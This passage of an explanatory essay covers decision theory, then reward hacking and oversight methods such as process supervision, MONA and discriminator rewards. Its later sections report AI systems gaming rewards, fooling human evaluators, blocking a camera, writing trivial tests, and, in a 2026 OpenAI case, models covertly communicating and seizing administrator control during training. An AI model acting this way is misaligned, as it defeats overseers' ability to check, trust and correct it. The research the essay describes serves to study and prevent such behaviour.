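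Greene objects that someone with no evidence wouldn't know what time it was. If the psychologist makes the prediction at noon on 1 July 2017, committing to refuse the bill helps only if you do it before then. With a nearly perfect predictor, the commitment is worthwhile if the chance that it is before then is above $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1%. Nobody knows how someone with no evidence should estimate that chance. If the psychologist made the prediction before you were born, your decision theory can't have influenced it, so the experiment tests whatever produced you instead.

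### Systematised winning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised a similar idea with the slogan that rationality is systematised winning. The word "systematised" excludes lucky wins. But if people with supposedly irrational reasoning predictably do better than you, Yudkowsky thinks you should reconsider what you call rational instead of complaining that the world is unfair.

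*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to win in this sense. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as though deciding what its decision procedure will output everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. No signal passes between them, but it makes little sense to imagine that only one of them gives a different answer. An accurate predictor is like the second calculator, so a follower of FDT takes one box, even when both boxes are transparent.

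Followers of FDT don't treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion causes people both to enjoy smoking and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading of EDT, an evidentialist refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions. The case is weaker evidence against EDT than it looks, since some evidentialists argue they would smoke too, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused".

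Their blackmail example shows more clearly what it means to score a whole disposition. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causalists and evidentialists pay once they have the letter, since losing $1,000 is better than losing a million, so she sends them letters. Followers of FDT refuse, so she leaves them alone unless she makes a mistake. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. Among 10,000 people of each kind:

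| | Letters received | Loss per letter | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pay (CDT and EDT) | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000,000 |
| People who refuse (FDT) | 9 | $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 |

If her error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more than paying on average, and followers of FDT would pay as well.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in a leading philosophy journal. The title refers to a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death was already expecting him. Whichever city a causalist expects to choose, they have a reason to choose the other. A follower of FDT accepts that Death will be in whichever city they choose, so they stay in Damascus and save the cost of the journey.

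*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT has conceptual problems of its own. To use FDT, an agent has to work out what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output than it does, which is like asking what the world would be like if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Nobody has a general method for doing this.

### Problems that punish a theory

No decision theory does best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. These followers would usually do badly, but they would get rich if a predictor decided to reward them and nobody else. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They say they have found no intuitively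 fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but admit that they can't define fairness precisely.

This restriction excludes Schwarz's dinner, where the host serves good food only to philosophers who have endorsed CDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) offers a similar example, a law under which the government tortures anyone who believes in FDT. One reader replied that somebody could invent such a law against any theory. Greene excludes these cases too, since a flu medicine isn't ineffective just because somebody poisons everyone who takes it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is different, because she rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, even out of superstition.

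Excluding worlds that punish agents for following a particular theory is reasonable, but it gives up the simple idea that the best theory is the one whose followers do best. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), points out that an engineer in a world that punished FDT would be wise not to build an agent that followed it. Anyone who wants to ignore the punishment has to separate the results of a theory's choices from the other results of following it.

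That separation is difficult even when no theory is named. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who punishes any player who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT. Fiona always loses, but a causalist might win. The punishment depends only on what the player does, yet the game seems rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with a causalist's result against a copy of that causalist, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

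Schwarz argues that the definition of fairness also depends on which theory one already accepts. If an outcome "depends" on behaviour whenever behaviour is evidence about it, EDT will often do best. A causalist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, so the problem isn't fair. FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" means roughly what FDT takes it to mean. Erica and Chloe had the same difficulty when they chose different long runs to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to their opponents' claim that two-boxing is better whatever is in the box, saying that it assumes CDT's way of imagining the alternatives. They then propose judging theories by the utility each achieves in practice, but people who disagree about the alternatives also disagree about how to measure that utility.

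### Paying $1 or burning to death

In the blackmail example, FDT's followers lose less as a group, but the nine who receive a letter each lose $1,000,000 by refusing to pay, while someone who pays loses only $1,000. Schwarz writes that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table", and he thinks the nine are making a terrible mistake by refusing, whether the blackmailer asks for $1,000 or only $1.

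One reader replied that with a perfect predictor, nobody who refuses would receive a letter, and with a very good one, refusers would receive letters too rarely to cancel FDT's advantage. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he would compare how people do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they got into them, and by that test selfish causalists generally do better. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

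*Decision Theory Anti-realism* offers an example that supports part of Schwarz's complaint. Someone has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. Under "Floating Decision Theory", they should float to the ground. The theory would get an excellent score if floating were an option, but floating isn't one. Refusing to pay a blackmailer is an option, so the example counts only against giving the refusal credit for preventing a letter that has already arrived.

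MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which a bad choice is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, while the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. She left a note saying she expected you to choose the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you will never meet another predictor or anyone else. A follower of FDT takes the left box, which saves $100 but burns them to death.

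MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell you to choose the best outcome when you know for certain what each choice will lead to. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski replied that we should judge strategies by their expected results before anyone sees the boxes. He was defending updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT whose followers use their original probabilities in this way. Someone who always takes the left box will almost certainly find it empty and pay nothing, while always taking the right box costs $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better strategy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). Another reader noted that this assumes the simulated person also saw a bomb. If the simulation showed an empty left box, anyone who sees a real bomb can tell that the predictor made a mistake, and can pay the $100.

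MacAskill had objected to Demski's standard with a simpler example. If you used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since discovered that you prefer hummus, you shouldn't choose avocado just because your old probabilities favored it. Demski answered that, even by those probabilities, the best strategy is to eat whichever you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich objection but doesn't resolve the bomb case. Demski's standard is precise, but the person looking at the bomb already knows that this is the unlucky case, and they need a reason to care about the cases that didn't happen.

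Followers of FDT may not even get the rewards that were meant to justify it. MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, the predictor could do better than chance by asking contestants where they come from. A follower of FDT would probably treat this as a mere correlation, like the lesion, and take both boxes. Schwarz describes a person who values existing but knows that having a child would make them miserable. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If this person follows FDT too, they have the child, because if FDT had recommended otherwise, they might not exist. A causalist in the same position stays childless and has a much better life.

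Neither critic denies that a disposition that leads to bad choices can be useful. MacAskill would evaluate acts and people separately, so betraying a partner could be the right act in a single case even though it is better to be a cooperative person. Schwarz would build a causalist agent with enough pride to prefer ruining a blackmailer to paying one. Such an agent would rarely receive threats and wouldn't need a new decision theory.

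### Why winning may not be enough

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) extend the criticism from decision theories to rules for forming beliefs. They consider several possible meanings of "winning" and argue that none gives much guidance without additional principles we accept for other reasons.

"Winning" could mean never choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. The forecaster who paid $1.20 for tickets worth $1 in total failed this test. But a forecaster who gives Donald Trump a 1% chance of victory and everyone else combined 99% would pass it, and so would one who reverses the numbers. The theorems behind this test show that people who avoid sure losses act as if they had some set of probabilities and goals, but not which probabilities are reasonable or that anyone has to calculate with them. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that people can avoid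 sure losses even if they use a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

It could also mean doing about as well as the best available method in the long run, as Schurz's meta-inductivist does. That helps someone who makes many similar predictions and sees the results. But Clifton and DiGiovanni are thinking of decisions such as how to prevent an AI catastrophe, where people can't try one method after another and a single mistake may be permanent.

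A method's good record matters only if whatever made it work is still present. Gut feelings, for example, are fairly good for judging people but poor for picking stocks, and we can roughly explain why. We need beliefs about causes to decide which past cases resemble the present one. If we trust those beliefs only because our past beliefs have done well, we need another reason to think that this record is relevant, and so on.

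Finally, people sometimes reject a rule because it recommends something that seems obviously wrong. For example, some reject using ranges of probabilities because this might leave us with no idea whether attempts to improve the distant future do more good than harm. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we care about consequences, our dislike of a recommendation isn't in itself evidence that following it would have bad consequences.

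They therefore think we also need "non-pragmatic" principles, which we accept because they seem right on reflection. Their examples include giving outcomes equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them, preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor), deferring to people who know more, and using a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single number. When these principles don't settle a question, they prefer to suspend judgement, and they accept that this may often leave them with no answer about the distant future.

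Some readers of *Winning isn't enough* doubted that anyone held the view it attacks. One said they knew of nobody who thought that avoiding sure losses was enough to guide action. The authors replied that arguments from sure losses are common, and pointed to comments that seemed to rely on the other meanings of winning too. Another reader argued that a choice can win even though it looks worse in every situation, if being disposed to make it prevents the situation from arising. That is true of one-boxing with transparent boxes, but the argument assumes that preventing a situation counts in favour of a choice made inside it, which Schwarz and MacAskill deny.

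A longer exchange concerned ranges of probabilities. Suppose you have no idea whether donating to a cause does good. A reader suggested researching it, then recommending a larger donation if the findings were favourable and a smaller one if they weren't. This seems better than doing the research and recommending nothing, so perhaps people who are uncertain about every act can still rank some plans. The reply granted this but said it doesn't show that the plan is better than skipping the research, which has side effects of its own. The reply also accepted that someone who picks a new acceptable plan every day could end up worse off than necessary. To prevent this, they have to rule out plans that looked worse from their earlier point of view.

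A reader on another forum objected that the principles on Clifton and DiGiovanni's list are really pragmatic, because we would abandon any of them if it kept leading us to false conclusions. People may come to trust the principles because of their track record, but that can't be the whole justification. The hypothesis that simple explanations worked until yesterday and will fail from now on fits the past perfectly. We reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and that reasoning already relies on Occam's razor.

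### Agents that learn from rewards

Training an AI system by reward may lead it to act as though it followed a decision theory, even if nobody gave it one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) studied agents that estimate from experience how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Their environments can respond to the agent's policy, meaning its probability of choosing each action. They proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, the agent then chooses only actions that are best given that it has that policy. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable.

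This can prevent an agent from learning the most profitable policy. Suppose a predictor knows that an agent takes one box with probability q but can't foresee individual choices, so she puts the million in the opaque box with probability q. The agent's average rewards are:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $10,000

An agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000 every time. But a learning agent has to try taking both boxes occasionally to keep its estimates up to date, and when it does, it gets $10,000 more on average. It therefore takes both more often, so q falls and the million appears less often. Taking both still pays $10,000 more than taking one, so rewarding each choice by its results gradually leads the agent to always take both and end up with $10,000 a game.

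If the predictor can instead foresee each individual choice with 90% accuracy, the agent's records will match the evidentialist's estimates, and the agent will learn to take one box. The same training can therefore produce an agent that looks like a causalist or an evidentialist, depending on what the predictor knows.

Some learning agents never settle on a policy. If Death knows only how likely an agent is to choose each city, the only ratifiable policy, ignoring travel costs, is to choose Damascus and Aleppo half the time each. An agent that always chose the city with the better record would soon find Death there and have to switch. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments a learning agent normally can't settle on one.

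An agent's score can also come from an overseer who judges its choices. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2021), Oesterheld asks which decision theory such an agent follows if it tries to maximise its score and the overseer scores each choice by its expected value. The agent uses a decision theory to predict its score, and the overseer uses one to calculate it.

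Suppose an overseer who follows EDT scores the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem without looking in the opaque box, and knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Taking one box gets the higher score, and since the agent's choice causes its score, even a causalist agent takes one box. The overseer's theory therefore determines the choice. If the overseer instead waits and scores the agent by the money it receives, the overseer has nothing to estimate, so the overseer's theory makes no difference. As in the original problem, a causalist agent then takes both boxes and an evidentialist agent takes one. A developer who wants the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choice therefore has to make sure the overseer scores the choice without seeing how it turned out.

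## Rewarding consequences or approving actions

An overseer who scores an action without seeing its results gives up information that would usually help. One reason to ignore results is that they can mislead. When an AI system earns a high reward in a way nobody expected, it may have found a better strategy than its designers knew about or a flaw in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which from the reward alone.

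### Move 37 and the flipped block

In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert commentators but turned out to be pivotal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses Move 37 alongside a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm's designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the block over so that the bottom face was on top, and it never learned to lift the block.

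Krakovna and colleagues see the same ingenuity in both cases, but the measure of success differs. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that leads to more wins is better, however odd it looks. The height of a face was only a stand-in for stacking, and the arm raised the face without stacking the block. A strategy's strangeness is a poor guide to its quality, since Move 37 baffled experts while a small child might think of flipping the block. Krakovna and colleagues put such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad.

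More reward doesn't help to tell them apart, just as additional correct calls wouldn't distinguish the honest forecaster from the cheat with a trick coin. Designers have to look at what the agent did or already have good reason to trust the measure.

Designers can also repair the measure. For the Lego task, they could require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But they can easily forget a condition, and a better learning algorithm is more likely to exploit the omission. Asking people to judge the results has the same weakness. In another experiment, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

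### The case for supervising process

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers should rely on measures of outcomes as little as possible. They described a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which developers train "end to end" by adjusting every part to improve the final score, to process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A process-based assistant would pin down the question, search for papers, exclude badly designed trials and trials on people unlike the user, and summarise the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

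Stuhlmüller and Byun first argue that if developers can train AI only on results, it will get better at persuading people sooner than it gets better at helping them plan. Developers can quickly find out whether a short conversation changed someone's mind, but the results of a policy over 30 years arrive too late to use in training.

The other argument is that powerful systems will game whatever outcome measure they are trained on. Nobody knows how to write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies, which can't fully distinguish what is good from what seems good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the score, a capable enough system will eventually do it. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect the two arguments to merge in the long run. Developers who only know how to train on outcomes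 either will be unable to use AI for most tasks they care about or will use systems that pursue flawed objectives very effectively.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always outperform process-based systems on any single metric. They also concede that it tends to be irreversible, because once developers tune every part to the overall score, the parts no longer have separate meanings that anyone could supervise. They hoped that process-based systems could resist this by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that made the other components harder to understand.

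One reader asked why anybody would install such a component when under strong pressure to improve the outcome metric. The reader thought modular systems might instead win because they cost less. For example, a company building a robot arm could combine a general-purpose vision network with a general-purpose movement network rather than train everything from scratch. A reply pointed out that developers have reason to care about method, since a system tuned only to score well in training may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions.

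Another reader doubted that a process made of understandable steps is itself understandable. This reader expected to predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome more carefully. This objection is serious when someone can check the outcome soon. More careful specification doesn't help with the 30-year policy, because even with a perfect definition of success, people would have to wait 30 years to apply it.

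In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun said it was undecided which of the two approaches would win. Rewarding outcomes has since worked better wherever a computer can check the answer. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) report that language models trained on "verifiable rewards", such as whether code passes its tests, dramatically outperform models that only imitate worked examples.

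AI models already game their rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. Asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%, and asking it not to reward hack lowered it to 70%. Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often, but Rogero finds that their hacks are more sophisticated.

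Developers usually respond by patching the loopholes that models exploit, which can only work for hacks that somebody detects. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI in 2026. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

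### Approving actions in advance

Stuhlmüller and Byun credit most of their new ideas to the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives his example of an agent named Arthur who works for a human named Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

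Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the contrast more formally:

- A goal-directed agent chooses the action that leads to the highest expected U, where U measures how good the resulting state of the world is.
- An approval-directed agent chooses the action a with the highest V(a), where V(a) is how good the operator would consider that action to be, on reflection.

Arthur can still carry out long projects, because Hugh will approve of actions that he expects to have good results later. But Hugh's expectations are what count, not Arthur's. Arthur should also be honest for as long as Hugh wants honesty, although *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* warns that the idea is much less simple than it sounds.

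Christiano described the hardest case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it works, which is judging by results again, or refuse and permanently give up a large class of things the AI might have done.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned approval into a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Rohin Shah, one of the team, says they got the idea from Christiano, partly through Uesato.

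An agent works in steps. It acts, sees what happens, and acts again, and each step earns a reward: r₁ for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent's first action to increase the expected value of:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An early action that earns no reward itself can still be worth taking if it makes a large reward possible later. Ordinary training gets most of its power from crediting actions for later rewards, which is also how AlphaGo could learn moves that only helped much later in the game.

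Myopic training sets γ to 0, so that only r₁ matters when training adjusts the first action. An agent trained like this has no incentive to set up a later hack, but it has no incentive to prepare for anything else either. MONA therefore adds a second term:

r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that looked promising to the overseer.

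Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In the first step it earns 0.9 if the tests are correct, whether they are thorough or trivial. In the second it earns the share of its own tests that the program passes, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones. With γ = 1, the two plans compare like this:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
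| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training credits to the tests | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| What MONA credits to the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests, while MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, even though no overseer has noticed anything wrong with them. But if thorough tests contained more mistakes and their first score were only 0.8, MONA would favour trivial tests too.

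Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step hack because it requires at least two steps. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. They prove that when an ordinary agent acts, it has control incentives over the current state and reward and all later ones. A MONA agent has them over the current state, reward and approval, but not over anything later, because later rewards don't appear in the quantity that MONA maximises and influencing them gains the agent nothing.

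The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. It also describes what training encourages, which may differ from what the trained agent wants. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that there are no guarantees. An agent might develop long-term goals that training never rewarded, and choose a single action that commits its future self to them. Each step toward a disastrous hack might also look best to the overseer.

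Shah treats MONA and feedback on each step as largely separate choices, since developers can reward every step and still let later rewards shape earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of how that can go wrong. The designers of a boat-racing agent gave it extra points for hitting green blocks along the course, to guide it towards the finish, but the agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Grading each step of a mathematical solution can leave a similar incentive in place if training adds the grades together.

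### Writing tests and blocking cameras

Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of the test-writing task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. Gemini read a description of a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a score for how many of its own tests the program passed. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

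The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also affected the training of the test-writing step. With ordinary training, the models learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Their programs passed these tests but did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on the hidden tests. They had also tried writing easy tests during training, but MONA didn't reinforce this strategy.

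This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the feedback was the same in both conditions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because the episodes had only two steps, the researchers designed the task to elicit hacking, and the instruction to program badly may have changed how the model explored.

Another of their experiments used a small grid to study longer plans. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera's view with a box. A game lasts at most 50 moves, so the agent loses at most half a point for moving, and scoring a second time always increases its total.

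Here the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Once the agent took enough future rewards into account, it began to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, but even with large errors they could find an intermediate horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. In a practical system, developers would have to find that horizon without already knowing what the hack was.

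*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with something closer to what a developer might have. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The first two rows below come from results Google DeepMind released for neural-network agents, and the last is Heath's best run with learned approval.

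| | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is much less impressive than the one above it, because an agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole is very unlikely to get two in. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each set-up once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or the hack.

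### Foresight and hindsight

In MONA, the overseer must base approval on foresight. The overseer may spend weeks on research or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not try the action out and score the result. When Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from outcomes instead, reward hacking returned, even though the agent was still trained myopically.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, starting with the safest. The overseer could approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, and they expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be to the agent, which is easier than devising the whole plan. The overseer could also use a prediction market, but traders might foresee that an action will lead to a high final reward without caring whether it does so through a hack,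 and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. In the least safe version, the overseer plays out the whole task, sees the final reward and passes it back as approval, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

One good argument for rewarding consequences is that it can reduce flattery. Chatbots sometimes flatter users because people give high ratings to replies that agree with them. Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens after someone follows the chatbot's advice, so that bad advice no longer looks good. Hindsight helps here because flattery is a one-step hack that works by seeming better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues would rather deal with flattery by other means than bring back an incentive for multi-step hacks.

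An overseer who judges actions by foresight can also use a little hindsight. A reader asked Farquhar and colleagues whether a computer-using agent would learn actions that impressed its overseer but accomplished nothing. Shah replied that an overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent should have clicked "Book", but would see the mistake in the history and approve going back. For this kind of work, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action. That seems reasonable for a click, but it would be riskier for an action whose immediate effect could do serious harm or mislead the overseer.

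### What approval costs

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer from a long list. A separate penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Rogero recounts another case, from 2026, in which OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to give it a "nerdy" personality. Replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins happened to score higher, so the model kept mentioning them.

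Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect and do less damage, provided developers keep the steps small enough to evaluate. Keeping the steps small limits how much the agent can do between evaluations. The limit gets tighter as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can do more harm in a single step.

The other drawback is that a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning to play Move 37, because an overseer who knew Go well would have disapproved of it. Such an agent could still outperform people by working faster or at a larger scale, or by finding a new strategy and explaining convincingly why it should work. But it would miss strategies that work for reasons nobody can follow. Giving those up would be pointless in Go, where a win is unambiguous. It makes more sense for an agent running a company, where a rise in reported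 profit might come from a brilliant plan or from fraud.

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), written before MONA had its name, argues that process-based supervision gives up far more than an occasional stroke of genius. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine writing each email while believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge the draft. Someone in that position would care how the email looks but not at all whether anyone answers it.

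For such an agent to be useful, the auditor has to recognise which actions advance the project. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question or one of many that only sound right, and the auditor might have to redo much of the design work to tell which. Requests for information are harder still to judge. If the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure.

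Byrnes also questions the word "process". He argues that the overseer can inspect each step but may not see the thinking that produced it, and so is still judging results, on a smaller scale. This is a fair description of MONA, which allows an agent to think for an hour in ways nobody can follow before it proposes an action. MONA's standard is procedure-based for the project as a whole but close to outcome-based for each step. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to limit the hidden thinking itself by splitting tasks into very small pieces.

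Byrnes agrees that the method would prevent one path to disaster, in which an AI grabs a little power, gets a better result, and learns from the reward to grab more. But an AI that is good at predicting approval needs to predict the future, and might come to care about the future in ways its developers never intended. Byrnes doubts that such an AI could do anything significant if it were held to these rules. These doubts assume a future AI that learns somewhat like human brains do, and Byrnes says they may not apply to language models.

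Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. That assumption is less certain given that OpenAI's models spent two months inside its software system.

### Right answers that look human

Damani and colleagues tried another way to keep the benefits of checkable results. They had a second model, the discriminator, learn to distinguish examples of good work from the first model's attempts. The reward for an attempt is:

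reward = C × D

C is 1 if the attempt passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the attempt came from the examples.

In one experiment, models repaired faulty programs. Models trained on the check alone learned to rewrite each program from scratch, although their instructions told them not to. Models trained with the combined reward fixed about as many programs and made small changes like those of human programmers. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%.

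In another task, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the file that would test it, a deliberate flaw that let the model pass by changing the test. Models that first imitated examples and were then rewarded only for passing the test cheated more than 96% of the time. With the combined reward, they cheated 1% of the time, and the share of problems they solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%. The examples in this task came from an OpenAI model, not from people, and a tenth of them contained cheating.

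Multiplying the two scores, instead of adding them, can stop cheating from being rewarded more than honesty. Suppose an honest attempt has a 30% chance of being right and a D of 0.5, while a cheat always passes but has a D of 0.02. Adding the scores would give cheating 1.02 and honesty an average of 0.8. Multiplying them gives cheating 0.02 and honesty an average of 0.15. Cheating still became more common for a short time early in training. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator then learned to recognise it, and the reward for cheating collapsed.

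This method works on the one-step hacks that MONA doesn't prevent, but it needs good examples, and the training can be unstable. The discriminator also saw only the finished files, not the reasoning behind them, so it might miss a cheat that produced ordinary-looking files. It could also wrongly flag an honest solution unlike anything in the examples. A discriminator trained on the games of human experts, for example, would probably have marked Move 37 as machine-made.

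## Grading each step of a model's reasoning

When developers train a language model on mathematics and grade only its final answers, they give full marks to solutions whose mistakes cancel out. A computer can compare a final answer with the reference answer, but checking the working usually takes a person or another model.

### Two mistakes that cancel out

In its simplest form, outcome supervision gives the whole solution one score:

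R = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

Process supervision scores every step and combines the scores, most simply by adding them:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here n is the number of steps, and each r is 1 if that step is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a baker makes 7 trays of 8 rolls, sells 19 rolls and then bakes 5 more. The baker has 7 × 8 − 19 + 5 = 42 rolls left. Two models work it out like this:

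| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 × 8 = 54 (wrong) | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Step 2 | 54 − 19 = 37 (wrong) | 56 − 19 = 37 |
| Step 3 | 37 + 5 = 42 | 37 + 5 = 43 (wrong) |
| Outcome score | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of step scores | 1 | 2 |

A's two mistakes cancel out, because the first lowers the total by 2 and the second raises it by 2. Outcome supervision therefore scores A higher than B, while process supervision scores B higher.

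The step scores depend on what the grader counts as a correct step. The table scores each line as a separate piece of arithmetic. If the grader counts everything after the first mistake as wrong, A gets 0 instead of 1. If the grader only compares each result with the reference solution, A gets 2, because 37 and 42 both appear there. A careless step grader can therefore also miss one of the cancelling mistakes.

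Adding the scores also rewards padding. B could raise its total from 2 to 9 by inserting seven trivial truths such as "5 = 5". Using the share of correct steps doesn't solve this, since the padding would raise B's share from two thirds to nine tenths. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that scores each step by the logarithm of the probability that it is correct, as estimated by a grading model. These logarithms are never above zero, so an extra step can't increase the total. But small doubts about each step add up and lower the score of a long solution more than that of a short one, so a model could improve its score by leaving steps out.

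### Right answers with faulty working

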